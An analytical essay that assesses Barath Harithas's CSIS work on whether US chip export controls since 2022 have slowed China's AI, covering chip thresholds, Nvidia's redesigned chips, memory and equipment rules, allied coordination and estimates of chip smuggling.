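# Barath Harithas on whether US chip export controls have slowed China's AI

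## The controls of October 2022 and the chip loopholes closed in 2023

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Sellers need a government licence, which officials often refuse, before they can send listed goods to a given country or company. Barath Harithas, who studied the controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, gives no yes-or-no answer on whether they have slowed Chinese AI. In CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* he argues that the controls on finished chips leak and at best make chips more expensive for China in the short run. For him, the important questions are whether China learns to make such chips at scale and, as he adds in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, whether it can still gather enough of them once training a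 single leading AI model takes millions of chips.

Harithas was a senior fellow in CSIS's Economics Program and its Scholl Chair in International Business. He still held the post in March 2025, when Singapore's semiconductor association, SSIA, announced him as the speaker for its *Virtual Fireside Chat Assessing Implications of BIS Export Controls* (2025); CSIS now lists him as a former fellow. His papers on the subject span about a year and predate most of the events that test his judgment. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study of smuggling, came out on 9 April 2024. *From Reaction to Strategy*, an essay on enforcement, appeared by the end of October in a collection for the next US administration. CSIS published *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules of 2022 to 2024 that he wrote with Andreas Schumacher, a visiting fellow, on 12 December.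 *Securing the AGI Laurel* covers China's computing power, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from early 2025, covers a US rule for third countries.

### Chips, tools and parts

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic, repeated until the numbers inside the model settle at useful values. No single chip is fast enough, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which exchange partial results. Harithas says GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on about 25,000. A developer's computing power, or compute, therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates, how many chips there are and how quickly data moves between them.

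Few firms can supply any of this. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Chip designers use electronic design automation software, mainly from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens. A chip factory needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced of these come from ASML in the Netherlands. It also needs equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The machines contain specialised parts, such as the light sources Cymer makes in California.

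On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, acted on all of these levels at once. (Harithas and Schumacher head their account "September 2022", probably because Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, announced the thinking in a speech that month.) BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China, and officials would review most applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted the tools for making advanced chips and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories produce them. For processors, CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* gives the cut-off as the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and anything finer. A third group of restrictions covered parts that China might use to build its own chipmaking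 machines. To reach sellers outside the United States, BIS relied on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which brings goods made abroad under US control if their makers used American technology, software or equipment.

Harithas and Schumacher see the controls as a deliberate sequence in which each layer blocks a way around the one before it. A ban on chips alone would have led China to buy the tools to make them, and a ban on chips and tools would have led it to buy the parts to make the tools.

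### A squeeze or a freeze

In their reading, officials "engineered" the controls on China "to degrade its AI capabilities over time" and never meant to stop its progress at once. Others at CSIS saw a more ambitious aim in the same rule. *A Seismic Shift*, written soon after the rule came out, describes measures intended to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's ability to develop chips.

The text of the rule does not settle whether the controls were meant to work quickly or gradually. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified them by the use of AI and supercomputers in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It wrote of limiting China's ability to obtain chips and develop AI for such ends, but gave no timetable. BIS did act in a hurry, and companies complained that they had had no time to prepare. The agency replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*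 (2023) that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. But that haste also fits a gradual approach quite well, since a large stockpile would delay the controls' effects.

A better reason to agree with Harithas is that the compute behind leading models is growing. If it stayed constant, Chinese laboratories could make up for a ban on the best chips by buying more of the second-best. If the requirement rises from 25,000 chips to millions, as the estimates Harithas cites for 2030 suggest, the same ban becomes a bigger obstacle every year. One weakness of his reading is that defenders of a policy said to work "over time" can answer almost any bad news by asking for a few more years. But his claim can be tested, because he names things one could observe, namely Chinese chip production at scale and the compute that a single Chinese laboratory can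 assemble.

### Three ways round a threshold

*Where the Chips Fall* sorts the weaknesses of the controls into three kinds. Technical gaps arise when regulators choose a fixed criterion that misses what matters. Legal circumvention is when a company redesigns a product to fall just below the limit. Illicit evasion covers smuggling and other breaches of the law. The 2022 chip rule had all three weaknesses within a year.

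BIS controlled a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was on calculation speed, which the later rules call total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication cancels that advantage. BIS explained that 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800, which was the limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

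Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models at the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The chip reached both limits, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence.

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with a slower interconnect, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer and much faster H100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), both chips had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, though Harithas and Schumacher give 300 for the H800. The A800's interconnect was a third slower than the A100's, but its TPP was still 4,992, above the limit. It was legal because the rule restricted only chips that met both the TPP and interconnect conditions.

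BIS came to think this was not a serious loss. It judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek later used H800s for its language model. Harithas counts 790,000 A800s and H800s in China from before the ban, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. That is more than thirty times the number of chips he gives for GPT-4.

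In Harithas's scheme, the A800 falls under legal circumvention, and the regulators' reliance on interconnect speed, which made the chip possible, falls under technical gaps. Both categories describe the same loophole, the first from the seller's side and the second from the regulator's. Nvidia was not the only firm to find such a loophole. The Congressional Research Service reports that Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory chip maker, apparently recalculated the features of its own products so that they fell below the 2022 limits.

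Harithas and Schumacher also complain that manufacturers could get around the interconnect limit by understating a chip's speed or by selling chips with "configurable" speeds that the customer could raise after the sale. Understatement was possible, because BIS took the speed from the maker's own manual or brochure. But the 2022 text covered any chip that had the forbidden speed or was "programmable" to have it, so a chip that the buyer could switch back to 600 gigabytes per second was controlled from the start. The weakness that mattered was that Nvidia could meet the limit honestly and still sell a very good chip.

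The other technical gap was harder to close, because no limit on individual chips could fully remove it. Training a model takes a certain amount of computation, which a buyer can get from fewer strong chips or more weak ones. Using weak chips costs more in hardware, electricity and engineering, and the more chips there are, the more time they spend exchanging results. Harithas and Schumacher call it "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". The inefficiency does not stop a company or government that cares more about having a leading model than about the expense. This is the main reason Harithas thinks chip controls do little in the short run beyond raising China's costs.

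The two authors list purchases through foreign subsidiaries and partners, as well as stockpiling, under illicit evasion, but neither fits that label well. The 2022 rule mainly targeted buyers inside China, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could often lawfully buy chips for use in the country where it operated, and stockpiling chips before a ban is legal. Smuggling, the subject of Harithas's April 2024 study, fits the label better.

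### What changed in October 2023

BIS rewrote the chip rule in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. The new rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion, so it covered both the A800, whose TPP of 4,992 was over the limit, and the H800.

*Where the Chips Fall* misstates what happened to the speed limit. Harithas and Schumacher write that BIS reduced it "from 4,800 to 1,600 Giga operations per second", but both the unit and the reduction are wrong. The limit is measured in trillions of operations multiplied by bits. BIS kept 4,800 as a limit that applies by itself and added lower limits, starting at 1,600, that apply only in combination with a new measure. Law firms read the rule this way at the time. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the "preexisting" performance threshold as the first of two parameters in the new rule, either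 of which is enough to bring a chip under control.

The new measure is performance density, which Rapa (2024) defines in *The Silicon Curtain* as TPP divided by the area of silicon. Harithas and Schumacher explain that BIS wanted it because a physically small chip can have a modest TPP and still be as efficient as the best chips. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100's design into two equal halves and sold them separately. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800. Its area would also be half as large, so its density would equal the A100's, and a limit on density would catch it.

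The amended entry sets four tests for chips designed or marketed for data centres, and a chip that meets any one of them needs a licence. The table applies the tests to the H20, a cut-down H100 that Nvidia announced for China in November 2023. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9.

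| Test for a data-centre chip (October 2023) | The H20 (TPP 2,368; density 2.9) |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Below |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | TPP too low, by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | Density too low |

A margin of 32 points on a limit of 2,400 is about 1.3 per cent, which is too small to be accidental. The table also shows why the mistake about the threshold matters. A flat limit of 1,600 would have barred the H20 from the first day, but Harithas counts H20s among the modified chips that China could buy in 2024 and 2025.

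The A800 matched the A100 in arithmetic, but the H20 does less than half as much, so a Chinese company needs a little over two H20s to replace one A100. The update therefore made compute more expensive on the chips Chinese companies could still lawfully buy from Nvidia, which is what Harithas says chip controls can do. But it did not limit the number of chips they could buy below the threshold, so companies with enough money could still use many weak chips in place of a few strong ones.

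In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the Reagan National Defense Forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20, the next such redesign, was already public, but BIS did not require a licence for it until 2025, under another administration, which allowed sales again within months. When a regulator publishes exact thresholds, chip designers know what to design around, and the regulator takes far longer than a day to respond. Vaguer criteria would have been harder to design around, but exporters had complained that even the 2022 text was too complex to follow, and BIS had promised them something simpler.

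To curb purchases through third countries, BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China to what Harithas and Schumacher count as 43 more countries. They describe these as nations "with strong ties to China", which is looser than the legal test BIS applied. It used existing US lists of countries that raise concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, and left out close partners. For most of the added countries it adopted a presumption of approval, so exporters needed a licence but could usually expect to get one. The rule was stricter about ownership, to target foreign subsidiaries. Officials would presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going somewhere else on the list. The requirement did not cover Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil until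 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added them because of the risk of diversion there.

All four tests in the table measure arithmetic, not memory. Nvidia cut back the H20's processing cores but gave the chip high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as optimised for memory bandwidth and for inference, which means running models after they are trained. During inference, a chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

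## The December 2024 update: memory, chipmaking machines and allies

The October 2023 rule dealt with chips that China could buy. A few weeks before it came out, Huawei had begun selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre main processor made in China by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020. Nanometre figures are labels for generations of chips, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The 2022 controls were meant to stop China at 14 to 16 nanometres.

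SMIC managed this without the best lithography machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print the finest layers of a chip in one exposure. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC used deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In "immersion" DUV machines, a layer of water between the lens and the silicon sharpens the image, but lines as close together as a 7-nanometre chip needs would still blur. SMIC therefore used a technique called multi-patterning, splitting each dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn, each filling gaps in the last. In the CSIS guide *Where the Chips Fall*, Harithas and Schumacher compare this to overlaying stencils, and note that TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips the same way.

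The method is expensive. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on DUV machines the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which takes the technique further, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, according to the same report, and as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. If the 40 to 50 per cent refers to the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips, each working chip costs several times as much as TSMC's.

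Harithas and Schumacher treat the phone as the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated Chinese workarounds. But as Gregory Allen points out in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest, three months before the controls began. The controls therefore could not have stopped SMIC from developing the process. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had said they would shut down SMIC's advanced production. They failed to do that, but they did hold back its growth. SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, and at the end of 2024 it was still processing only in the low tens of thousands.

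### The ban on high-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its next big package of export controls on 2 December 2024. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two aims: to slow China's development of advanced AI and to impair its development of its own chip industry.

The 2023 tests had not covered memory. Harithas and Schumacher call the mismatch between fast processors and slow memory the "memory wall". They put ordinary memory at 25 gigabytes per second and modern high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times as fast. If the numbers inside a language model fill 70 gigabytes and the chip must read all of them for each word it writes, the reading takes 2.8 seconds per word at the lower speed and about a fiftieth of a second at the higher speed.

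Harithas and his co-author think that controlling HBM could work better than controlling AI chips alone, since so few companies can make it. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 per cent of the market, Samsung 38 and Micron 9. BIS could reach the two South Korean firms, which together supplied 91 per cent, only through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies because they use American equipment. The HBM limit is based on how much data a memory stack delivers per second for each square millimetre of its area. HBM2, a version from 2016, may still go to China under strict conditions, but HBM2E and everything newer may not. Huawei's best AI processors used Samsung's HBM2E.

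The ban covers only memory sold separately. Allen notes that memory already fixed to a processor falls under the ordinary chip limits. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 with HBM3, a newer type than Huawei could now buy. As a result, the ban greatly hindered Chinese companies that wanted to replace Nvidia's chips, with little effect on the Chinese laboratories that used them. That counts in the ban's favour by the standard Harithas prefers, which is whether China can make the technology itself.

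The December 2024 rule was poorly timed. Reuters reported in late July that memory controls were likely, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August, four months before the rule. BIS also did not add Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's strongest maker of ordinary memory, to the Entity List, the US list of companies to which exports need a licence. Allen reports that CXMT had begun buying equipment for HBM in February 2024.

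### Machines made outside the United States

Before December 2024, an American toolmaker that could not ship a machine from California to an advanced Chinese factory could often ship the same model from Singapore or Malaysia. Harithas and Schumacher say this was legal, even when the customer was on the Entity List, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing the machine.

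CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also by Allen, gives a rough measure of the scale by dividing the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales to China by US exports of such equipment to China. The ratio rose from 1.1 in 2016, when nearly all the equipment was shipped from the United States, to 3.1 in 2024, which implies that about two-thirds came from elsewhere.

BIS responded with a Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking equipment and a provision on American content. US controls normally reach a foreign product only if American parts make up 25 per cent of its value. For the listed machines that threshold is zero, so one American chip inside is enough. The official summary refers to chips in the machine, but Harithas and Schumacher describe the provision as covering equipment "produced in facilities containing even a single U.S. chip", which would include almost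 every factory on Earth. The actual provision is still very broad, since any modern machine tool contains chips. Allen observes that under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, even a Chinese machine containing only Chinese chips could be covered, because American equipment would have helped make those chips. He doubts that BIS expects Chinese firms to comply. The rule is aimed at American and allied companies, which can be fined.

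The package also covered 24 types of equipment and three types of software. Some are "node-agnostic" tools, which work for both old and new generations of chips, and BIS added several specifically to make multi-patterning harder.

### Company names and a bridge between factories

Huawei's suppliers were another problem because many had no visible link to it. Harithas and Schumacher name SwaySure, PXT and Qingdao Si'En as chipmakers that had operated with few or no restrictions "under the guise of independence". In December BIS added all three to the Entity List, along with two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, that had bought into chip companies.

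The two authors count 16 companies under a special designation that cuts them off from a wider range of foreign-made tools, and "140 other companies" added to the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) explains that these groups overlap, since nine of the 16 were among the 140 new entries and the other seven were already listed.

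Their oddest example is a pair of SMIC factories, one for advanced chips and one for older types. Sellers could supply the older plant far more freely, but SMIC had joined the two with a bridge, where an automated overhead track carried wafers across, so in practice they were one factory. BIS responded by making a physical link to an advanced plant a "red flag", which an exporter must resolve before shipping.

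This puts the burden on the seller, who may not want to know. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Allen quotes, had accused SMIC of buying tools "for 28nm" and using them to make 7nm chips. Most such tools can do both. A false statement about what a machine will make next year is harder to detect than a bridge, which any visitor can see.

### Chips in a box, machines in thirteen containers

Harithas had set out his own priorities five weeks earlier in *From Reaction to Strategy*, which CSIS dates to 29 October 2024. In it, he argues that the controls' effect depends on the product, so he gives no single verdict on them.

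Harithas finds far less evidence of smuggling for EUV machines than for chips, which smugglers have reportedly moved in orders worth over $100 million. Nvidia shipped more than a million leading chips in 2023, at about $40,000 each. A single freight box holds 609 of them, worth some $24 million. ASML sold 53 EUV machines that year. Harithas prices them at $350 million each, towards the top of the American Enterprise Institute's range of $150 million to $400 million, and says that one fills 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates. The buyer then needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

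His first recommendation is therefore that officials should focus on areas where compliance is easiest to secure: chipmaking equipment, "especially EUV machines", parts for service and repair, and design software. The "true litmus test" of the controls, according to the CSIS essay, is their effect on China's drive to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

The argument is right about smuggling, but China bought the machines that mattered rather than smuggling them. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024, of which 129 were the immersion type that SMIC uses for 7-nanometre chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers took about 70 per cent of these, or some 90 machines. Most were from the NXT:1980 series, just below the NXT:2000i, the model at which the restrictions began. ASML already had these machines in its catalogue, so it did not need to design a new product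 to get under a limit, as Nvidia had done with the A800.

Servicing looks like the most far-sighted item on Harithas's list. Immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site in China. The United States and its allies can withdraw the engineers and stop supplying spare parts, even though they cannot take back machines already sold.

### Keeping allies in step

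The US controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the lithography machines. The United States reached an informal, unpublished agreement with both governments in Washington in January 2023. In March, according to Harithas and Schumacher, the Dutch agreed to restrict the NXT:2000i and tools that could help with multi-patterning. Japan then expanded its controls to a wider range of equipment. The Dutch did not extend theirs to more immersion machines and to measuring and inspection tools until September 2024, which gave Chinese factories almost two years to stock up.

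Under the December 2024 package, a machine that a Japanese or Dutch company exports from its home country is exempt from the new US rule if that country applies equivalent controls. Allen counts 33 countries on an exemption list. *Where the Chips Fall* mentions carve-outs "offered" to Germany, South Korea and Singapore, but South Korea and Singapore were not on the list. South Korea might receive an exemption later if it adopted matching rules. Harithas and Schumacher also write that Japan and the Netherlands "have already aligned", but on 3 December The Asia Group, in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), still expected both to announce further controls within weeks in return for their exemptions.

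In October Harithas had described a stalemate in which Washington expected its allies to copy its controls, while the allies held back for fear that each concession would set a precedent. He proposed a "highest-common-denominator" approach, meaning the strictest controls that all could accept, even if these were weaker than the American ones. This would require the United States to take its allies' economic losses seriously, and the allies to accept that Washington might impose something harsher on them if they did nothing. He does not say which machines the agreement would cover, which is what the governments disagree about.

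The December guide also warns that "aggressive U.S. tariffs or heavy-handed negotiation tactics" could drive partners away, noting that South Korea's president had just declared martial law and that coalitions in Japan and Germany were fragile.

The harsher measure, the MATCH Act, is now before Congress. Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match US limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment itself. The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*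 (2026). In July members of Congress moved to add three export-control measures against China to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip bills in the same package.

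The bill would carry out much of Harithas's first recommendation, including the part on servicing, but through the kind of pressure he warned about. The dispute with the Dutch is about who decides what a Dutch company may sell, and has little to do with the tariffs and weak coalitions he also feared.

### What China could make by late 2026

SMIC is still growing but remains short of advanced capacity. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China. But that total includes sales of many older chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited output at 7 nanometres a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips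 than the quality of the designs. Huawei's flagship phone processor, the Kirin 9030, uses a newer SMIC process that Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, still places in the 7-nanometre class. It packs transistors more densely than before but lags well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

A shortage of lithography machines does not seem to explain this. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that the 90 or so immersion machines China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. SMIC's output at the end of that year was a few hundred thousand. The calculation assumes the machines never stop, and Chinese factories also need them for older chips, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Some of the machines were probably still in storage. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling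 to "digest" what they had bought. Even so, poor yields and bottlenecks elsewhere in the factory probably limit SMIC at least as much as the number of lithography machines. This supports Harithas's longer list of targets more than his emphasis on EUV.

The December package did not end ASML's sales to China, which accounted for more than a third of the company's revenue in 2024 and nearly a third in 2025.

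Evidence on memory is thinner. CXMT announced in September 2026 that its fifth generation of ordinary memory was in mass production (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The chips it showed were LPDDR5X, a type used in phones and laptops. They are a real advance for the company, but they are not HBM. In April, the American Enterprise Institute listed memory among the three main bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips.

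In *Securing the AGI Laurel* Harithas relayed reports that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype, with 5-nanometre production planned for 2026 and volume manufacturing for 2027. In October 2026 a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), but this is far short of announcing production. A Chinese start-up has demonstrated one component, a 15-watt light source, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* judges to be years from viability. ASML's production machines use sources of hundreds of watts. The 2026 date has almost certainly slipped, and the 2027 date looks unachievable. This assessment is uncertain because Harithas also predicted, in the same CSIS paper, that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances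 only one or two years after they happen.

China has come much further with DUV. By July 2026 it had begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). SMIC and Huawei are each testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. The Financial Times reported that the machine uses Zeiss lenses (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so Yuliangsheng must have got them indirectly. A lens is much easier to move than a whole lithography machine, so the advantage Harithas saw in controlling bulky equipment shrinks when a Chinese firm can assemble the machine at home from imported parts.

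### Whether controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

Many critics think the controls are self-defeating. If China cannot buy foreign machines, its factories have to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese toolmakers the customers and experience they lacked. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* adds that American firms lose sales, which leaves them less money for research. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, likewise said in October 2026 that further limits would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has billions in sales at stake, but his argument could still be right.

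Allen replies that in 2015, three years before the first modern chip controls, a Chinese government roadmap already called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. He also points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without any US controls to provoke it. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, or 15 per cent by another estimate. Their research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Meanwhile, the big foreign toolmakers sold more to China than ever.

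Those figures show that the controls did not create China's equipment industry, but they are weaker evidence that the controls did nothing to speed its growth. Allen grants that stockpiling foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones, which would hide any stimulus from the controls. He also says that in 2019, when no significant controls applied to Yangtze Memory, the Chinese memory maker assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology purely because it feared controls would come. His research figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts.

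That omission has become more serious. Huawei now invests across China's lithography suppliers and helps them get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. Before that, according to Stanciuc, China had ambition and scattered suppliers, but nobody with the leverage to make a factory commit to an unproven domestic tool. Huawei probably would not have taken on this job if it could still order its chips from TSMC. The controls probably strengthened China's will to build these machines, while making the parts and expertise harder to get. So far the second effect looks larger, since the immersion machine arrived more than a year after the roadmap's deadline and contained German lenses.

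## Smuggling, enforcement and the 2025 rule for third countries

Chips are far easier to smuggle than chipmaking machines. Harithas's first paper on the controls, in April 2024, was about how smugglers might move chips to China. Nobody knew then how many were getting through. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that the trade was still fairly small but would probably grow.

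Harithas followed a chip from its first sale to its final buyer, looked for weak points, and rated a smuggler's chance of evading detection as low, medium or high. He did not try to count smuggled chips. Analysts usually reasoned from earlier cases, such as Russia's evasion of chip controls after it invaded Ukraine, but he thought this relied too much on the circumstances of particular countries.

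Harithas divides chip smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting them past customs, moving them out of the port, and transshipment, which means routing goods through third countries to hide their destination. The 11 tactics he lists include false buyers, bribery, concealment and the misuse of ordinary freight. He rates the smuggler's chances as low for one tactic and as high or medium to high for the other ten.

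He concludes from this that evasion is probably more common than people believed. The ratings alone cannot establish that, because they estimate how often a tactic would work, not how often anyone tries it. To argue that people do try, Harithas points to the profit motive. If an H100 that costs $40,000 sold for three times as much on the black market, the smuggler would make $80,000 on each chip. The black-market price is hypothetical, and none of his case studies involves an AI chip. They cover goods such as cocaine, ordinary processors and electronics for Russia. One of the 11 tactics would ruin the chips, as he acknowledges, so it might help a rival study a design but would add nothing to China's compute.

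### Whether longer routes are safer

Harithas's boldest claim is that the risk of evasion "surges almost exponentially" as smugglers combine tactics and lengthen the route. But the chance of success falls exponentially as the number of checks grows. A shipment with a 90 per cent chance of passing each check will pass five checks 59 per cent of the time and ten checks 35 per cent of the time. Harithas partly concedes this when he writes that a single weak point, such as a poor forgery, can compromise the whole operation. He replies that smugglers with so much at stake will be at least half-competent, though competence only raises the odds at each check, and extra checks still lower the overall chance of success.

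His claim holds better for tracing chips than for stopping them. An investigator tracing a chip back to its seller needs help from every country on the route. If each of five countries helps half the time, the investigator can follow the whole trail about 3 per cent of the time. Each extra step gives officials another chance to stop a shipment, but makes it harder to find out afterwards who sent it. This supports the advice Harithas draws from his claim, to act before the chips leave their first port.

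The resale price also affects how many shipments a smuggler can lose and still break even. At triple the original price, a smuggler can lose two shipments out of three, ignoring other costs. Epoch AI puts real resale prices at roughly one and a half to two times the original. At double the price, half the shipments must arrive for the smuggler to break even. If a shipment has a 90 per cent chance of passing each check, the route can include at most six checks, so smugglers have good reason to keep their routes short.

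### Approving sellers and carriers in advance

Regulators usually blacklist companies after catching them, and smugglers then set up new ones. Harithas would instead allow only companies with prior approval to sell or ship controlled chips.

Under Harithas's proposal, distributors, resellers and carriers would attend a workshop led by BIS and local customs officials, pass a test, and take a refresher at least once a year. Every sale would have a digital waybill, a uniquely coded electronic shipping document listing the consignment's contents and destination. The buyer would have to name an approved carrier at the time of sale, or the seller would cancel the order. Each month, carriers would tell BIS about any consignment that had not arrived within two to four weeks, so that inspectors would know which sellers to visit. To encourage participation, resellers would receive a share of the waybill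 fees, and carriers who accept audits would get faster treatment at customs.

He would also create regional units in which two to four BIS specialists work with customs officers from partner countries. He prefers this to punishing the countries that smugglers use, because punishment would not give their customs services the equipment or motive they lack. Seven of the 11 tactics are more likely to succeed in developing countries, which he attributes to a lack of scanners, software and trained staff rather than bad faith. Customs services have traditionally watched imports, which bring in tariffs, and have little reason to slow exports on behalf of American policy. Even Germany, the European Union's largest exporter, brings fewer than a hundred criminal cases a year over export controls.

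### What the big cases looked like

Evidence on the scale of smuggling is now much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

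The figure blends two estimates. For the first, Epoch AI starts with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations. It lowers that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrives at about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

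The scaling-up matters most and has the least support. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. It built on CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took part of its own method from CNAS, so the three estimates do not independently confirm one another.

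Harithas was right to expect a very large smuggling trade, even by the low end of Epoch AI's range, though most of the smuggling came after he wrote. Epoch AI puts the total at 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, and thinks tighter controls contributed to the rise. Between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites.

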